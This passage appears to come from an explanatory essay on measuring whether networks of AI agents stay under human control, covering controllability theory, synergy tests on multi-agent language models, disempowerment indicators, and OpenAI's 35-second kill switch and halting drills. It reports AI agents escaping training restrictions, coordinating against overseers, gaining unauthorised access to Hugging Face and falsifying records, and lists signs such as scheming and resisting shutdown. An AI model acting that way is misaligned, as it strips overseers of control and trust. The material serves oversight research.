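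Networks that cross borders are harder to fit into this design, because no electorate could dismiss a global regulator. Tomašev and colleagues want countries to agree on common standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. Each government could then enforce the standards at home and answer to its own voters. But most of the world's people live in autocracies and can't reliably vote their governments out. The power to halt or expel any AI agent could make those governments harder to remove.

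## How to assess whether a network is out of control

A port authority that can pause bookings or expel an agent needs a way to check that these powers work. Researchers have proposed several measures, based on a network's structure, its members' behaviour or signs that people are losing influence. Engineers can also press the off switch and time how long the network takes to respond.

### Counting the levers

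In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how many members of a network an outsider must steer directly to steer them all. They called the directly steered members "driver nodes". In their model, each member is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. Each node's state is a number, such as how many lorries are waiting at a terminal. The outsider controls the network if she can bring all the numbers from any starting values to any values she chooses.

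To find the drivers, one picks as many arrows as possible such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. This set is called a maximum matching. The drivers are the nodes that no chosen arrow points to. Their number is N_D = max(1, N − |M*|), where N is the number of nodes and |M*| is the number of arrows in the maximum matching. The minimum is one because even a ring in which every node has a chosen arrow pointing to it needs outside input.

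| Five nodes | Arrows | Arrows in the maximum matching | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C → D → E | 4 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Hub: A points to B, C, D and E | 4 | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Ring: the chain, plus an arrow from E to A | 5 | 5 | 1, the minimum |

In the chain, steering A is enough, because each node passes the influence on. In the hub, all four arrows start at A, so the matching can include only one of them. B, C, D and E all receive the same signal from A, so they rise and fall together. An outsider who steers only A can't raise the number at B while lowering it at C. To control the whole hub, she also needs direct access to three of the four outer nodes.

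Liu and colleagues found that the number of drivers in real networks depends mainly on how many links each node has. The hardest networks to control are sparse ones in which a few hubs have far more links than the other nodes, and the drivers tend not to be the hubs. This suggests that a government that controlled the largest AI provider might still be unable to steer the provider's customers separately.

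The method needs only a map of the arrows, not their exact strengths, which are often unknown, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains. The method can also show how damage affects control. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) divides the number of drivers by the number of nodes, so that networks of different sizes can be compared. The chain needs one driver for five nodes, which gives a score of 0.2. If C fails, the two remaining pairs need two drivers for four nodes, and the score rises to 0.5. A network can therefore become harder to control even if none of its members has changed its aims.

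### Nodes with dynamics of their own

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that these counts depend on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the model, a node that nobody influences keeps its state for ever. Most real things don't behave like that. A nerve cell returns to its resting level, and molecules in a cell break down. Cowan and colleagues describe the change in a node's state as

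dx_i/dt = −p_i x_i + Σ_k a_ik x_k + Σ_j b_ij u_j

Here x_i is the state of node i, p_i is how quickly that node returns to rest on its own, a_ik is the influence of node k on node i, and b_ij is the effect of an outside input u_j on node i. In the original count, p_i was zero unless the map gave the node an arrow to itself. A nonzero p_i is mathematically equivalent to such an arrow. Five nodes with arrows to themselves have a matching of five, because no two of these arrows share a start or an end. The hub then needs one driver instead of four.

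If the four outer terminals clear their queues at different speeds, an outsider can bring them to different levels of crowding using A alone, by timing bursts of lorries well. Each burst from A affects all four terminals, but B may be back to normal while C is still crowded.

Cowan and colleagues call the idea that a single input is enough to control a real network neither reasonable nor practical. The input might have to be enormous, in which case the network is "almost uncontrollable". Holding several quantities steady also takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities, so one input could bring all five nodes to chosen values for a moment but keep only one of them there. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that a single driver may have to connect to every node, much as one decree may have to reach every company.

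The same hub therefore needs either four drivers or one, depending on a modelling choice, so the number of drivers is a poor test of whether a society controls its networks. Counting them also requires a map of the network, which outsiders seldom have and which can go out of date overnight if AI agents change their links. The count doesn't show who controls the drivers, so it could be the same for a secret police and an elected regulator. It is more useful for an authority to ask, as Cowan and colleagues do, how hard it would have to push and how many things it could hold steady at once.

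### Testing whether a group is more than its members

An overseer may also want to know whether forty booking agents are just forty separate programs or have become something like a team. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for this statistically with a guessing game. Ten agents, all running on the language model GPT-4.1, each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and they don't know one another's guesses or how many agents are playing. Suppose the total is 40 too low. If all ten agents add 10, it becomes 60 too high, and if they all then subtract 10, it is 40 too low again. They do better if some agents make large changes while others keep their numbers the same.

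Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

The tests look for synergy, meaning information that several things carry together but not separately. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is a simple example. The position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the lamp is on, but once you have learned how the lamp works, the positions of both tell you everything. One of Riedl's tests uses the formula

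S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *t* is the round. I(A; B) is how much A reveals about B, in bits. If S is positive, the group's error in one round predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added up.

The typical value was above zero under all three sets of instructions, and a test on pairs of agents gave a consistent result. The guesses of any three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in groups told to think about others. Riedl interprets this as a sign that the group had settled into a stable pattern, but these groups didn't solve the game significantly more often than the others. Groups did better when they combined synergy with alignment on the common goal, and neither predicted success alone.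 Three other large models gave similar results, while a small one mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

The test is much better at describing hundreds of groups than at judging one. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed individually, when about 5 per cent should pass by chance, and the strong result came from pooling them all. A harbour master has only one network and can't run it 200 times to get a pooled result. A high score also doesn't mean that people have lost control, because Riedl changed how the groups coordinated just by rewriting their instructions.

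In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that synergy should be the general standard for calling an AI system's behaviour emergent. They acknowledge that the full calculation is intractable for six or more parts, so researchers have to examine pairs or use summaries. They also explain that identical, synchronised parts can't produce synergy, because each provides the same information as the others. A thousand copies of one trading program that all sold at the same moment would therefore score low, despite the damage they could do. The failure of one part can also destroy synergy, whereas repeated information survives. If the same is true of large networks of agents, those with the most synergy may be easier to disrupt than a group of identical copies.

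### Signs that people are losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. These measurements would detect changes that no test of an individual AI system could, but each could give misleading results.

| Measure | What it could detect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national output, separate from the shares of labour and capital | Production that no longer needs people | If AI becomes very cheap, its share could fall while it does more of the work |
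| The share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Managers giving up their judgement | A manager who signs every recommendation may still count as the person deciding |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Money that moves without human approval | Millions of trivial purchases could hide a few important ones |
| The share of popular content that people create | Machines taking over culture | Much content has both human and AI contributors |
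| The complexity of laws | Laws that people can no longer follow | Tax codes were baffling long before AI |

None of these measures has an agreed danger level. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It suggests using forecasts and long-term studies to detect the trend sooner. These need early measurements for comparison, so it makes sense to start measuring before the danger levels are known.

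Researchers have begun to measure how AI might disempower individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. In some, the assistant wrote a complete script for a personal decision, and the user appeared to follow it word for word. In others, the user treated the assistant as an authority. Conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time in data from user feedback, though the reasons are uncertain. People who send feedback may not be typical users, and someone who copies an assistant's wording for a difficult message to a relative hasn't necessarily lost influence over society.

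Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, start from the behaviour of AI systems instead. They borrow a method that intelligence services developed during the Cold War to warn of attacks, which involves listing possible signs of a threat in advance and then recording which ones appear. They list seven:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while seeming to cooperate
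- manipulating users or operators, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour during use

Each of the seven signs has already appeared in experiments or in ordinary use. The evidence determines the warning level, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in controlled settings. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in ordinary use, at least three signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

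The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents coordinated against their overseers' wishes, gained access without permission and falsified records, which fits much of level 4. The scale also doesn't cover failures in which no agent misbehaves. If every booking agent at the port did what its owner asked and the fruit still rotted, the warning level could be 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions, but none of their seven signs measures how much people depend on the models.

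### Halting drills

Indicators don't show whether anyone could act on a warning. OpenAI had trouble acting on one in September 2026, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should stop. Somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

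In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for its research jobs. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of receiving the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how. Every job has an identity number, which the software that runs the models checks before producing anything. Once a person or a monitor cancels the number, the software refuses the job's requests. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every job.

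The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September, detection and human review took 18 minutes to begin, and the decision took much longer, so a faster switch alone would have helped little. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. The job's other software may keep running after the stop, but it gets no more output from the model.

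OpenAI has also tested detection by replaying records of the July attack to its new monitors, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. The monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but agents in a recording can't react to a new monitor, and OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like. The company also runs a harder test, in which teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape.

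Stopping also has drawbacks. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that research was substantially delayed and that the activity the company monitors required an estimated 20 per cent more computing.

### Stopping a network with many owners

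Control Room works because one company owns the checkpoint that all its research jobs must pass through. The port's forty companies have no such checkpoint, so they would first have to agree which agents were part of the problem and who could order a halt. Suppose each company has a 95 per cent chance of stopping its agents within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all forty do so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. The port may not need all forty to stop, but agents that keep running might take the berths that the others have released.

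Refusing all requests when the central system fails is also easier for a research lab than for a working port. OpenAI loses time and money when an experiment is delayed. If customs software refused every lorry because a shared checkpoint had broken down, food and medicine could be stuck at the gate. The port would need a safe way to keep some traffic moving, and agents might try to exploit it.

A drill could reveal such problems with little disruption. The harbour master could pause all bookings for ten minutes on a quiet Sunday, then record which companies received the order, how quickly they obeyed and what their agents did next. American stock exchanges must test their backup arrangements with selected members at least once a year. Wikipedia's owner, the Wikimedia Foundation, moves the site's traffic between data centres twice a year, and nobody can edit for a few minutes during the move.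 However, such drills test a plan under good conditions, because people who know when a pause is coming are better prepared than they would be in an emergency.

### Manual operation and outside audit

Halting a network is safer if people can do its work themselves. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three power companies. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

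The port could test this by running one terminal with telephones and paper for a day. The exercise would show whether staff still had the skills, contact details and legal permission to clear cargo. But it could overstate the port's readiness if managers borrowed the most experienced clerks from the other terminals, which they couldn't do if all the terminals failed together.

An outside auditor can check whether such exercises were realistic and look for failures that managers would rather not report. But it is hard for auditors to stay independent of a company that pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. An auditor with access to only one company's records also can't see what its agents have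 caused elsewhere. For the port, somebody would need the right to compare the records of all forty companies, and a way to check that agents hadn't altered them.

### Five questions

No single measure covers everything that matters. Chin and colleagues' four conditions of control suggest asking about goals, detection and intervention, and the drills add questions about cost and recovery:

1. Who sets the goals, and can they change them?
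2. Who would notice a failure?
3. Who can intervene, and how fast?
4. What would stopping cost?
5. Can people undo the change?

In the table below, an answer is "known" if it follows from published rules or if people have seen it happen. A "guess" may be reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

| | Wikipedia | An American stock exchange | One company's AI service | Agents from many companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
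| Goals | Volunteers make most of the rules, and the foundation makes some (known) | The exchange proposes rules and a regulator reviews them, but nobody sets the prices (known) | Managers choose the goals (known), but the model may have learned others (guess) | Each owner sets goals for its own agents, and nobody sets them for the whole (known) |
| Noticing | Editors often notice within minutes, but one hoax lasted almost ten years (known) | The exchange notices a crash within seconds, but fraud can take years to find (known) | Monitors have caught some failures and missed others (known), and may miss new kinds (guess) | Victims may notice before any owner does (guess) |
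| Intervening | An editor can undo a change within seconds (known) | Automatic safeguards can pause trading within seconds (known) | OpenAI can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order (known only from the company) | Owners can halt their own agents (known), but how long it would take to halt enough of them is a guess |
| Cost of stopping | Small for a day (known), uncertain for a year (guess) | Bearable for several days (known), much greater for months (guess) | Delays and lost business (known), and perhaps danger if hospitals depend on it (guess) | Probably higher the more firms depend on the agents (guess) |
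| Undoing | Editors can restore old text (known), but not correct everyone who believed it (guess) | The exchange can cancel some trades, but not every loss (known) | The company can bring back an older model, but can't recall stolen data (known) | Firms could return to older methods if they kept the staff and equipment (guess) |

Past interruptions give some evidence of how much harm stopping a network would do. English Wikipedia's editors blacked out the site for 24 hours in January 2012 to protest against proposed American copyright laws, and readers managed without it. The New York Stock Exchange closed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reopened six days later. Neither case shows how much harm a much longer stop would do.

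The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because one bad answer can cancel several good ones. A switch that works in 35 seconds is useless if nobody notices the failure for a week. The answers also depend on who is asking, since an AI company's managers have powers that a ministry relying on the company's service lacks.

The last column has the most guesses, partly because it describes agents that share no rules. Lee and colleagues contrast trading programs, which work under strict rules, with agents on the open internet that have no common protocol or way to settle disputes. If the port registered every agent, kept a common log and required a working pause signal, the answers for the port on noticing and intervening could become more like those for a stock exchange. Regular drills would show whether the rules worked in practice.

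Whether people can undo a change is harder to test, because a ten-minute pause shows only that the software restarts. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition for permanent disempowerment is that no realistic means of recovery remains, which depends on what people could still do years later. The port could get some evidence by repeating its day of manual work every year with ordinary staff. If the terminal handled 60 per cent of its normal traffic by hand in the first year and only 30 per cent five years later, the port would be losing its ability to return to manual work, even if the booking agents had worked perfectly throughout.
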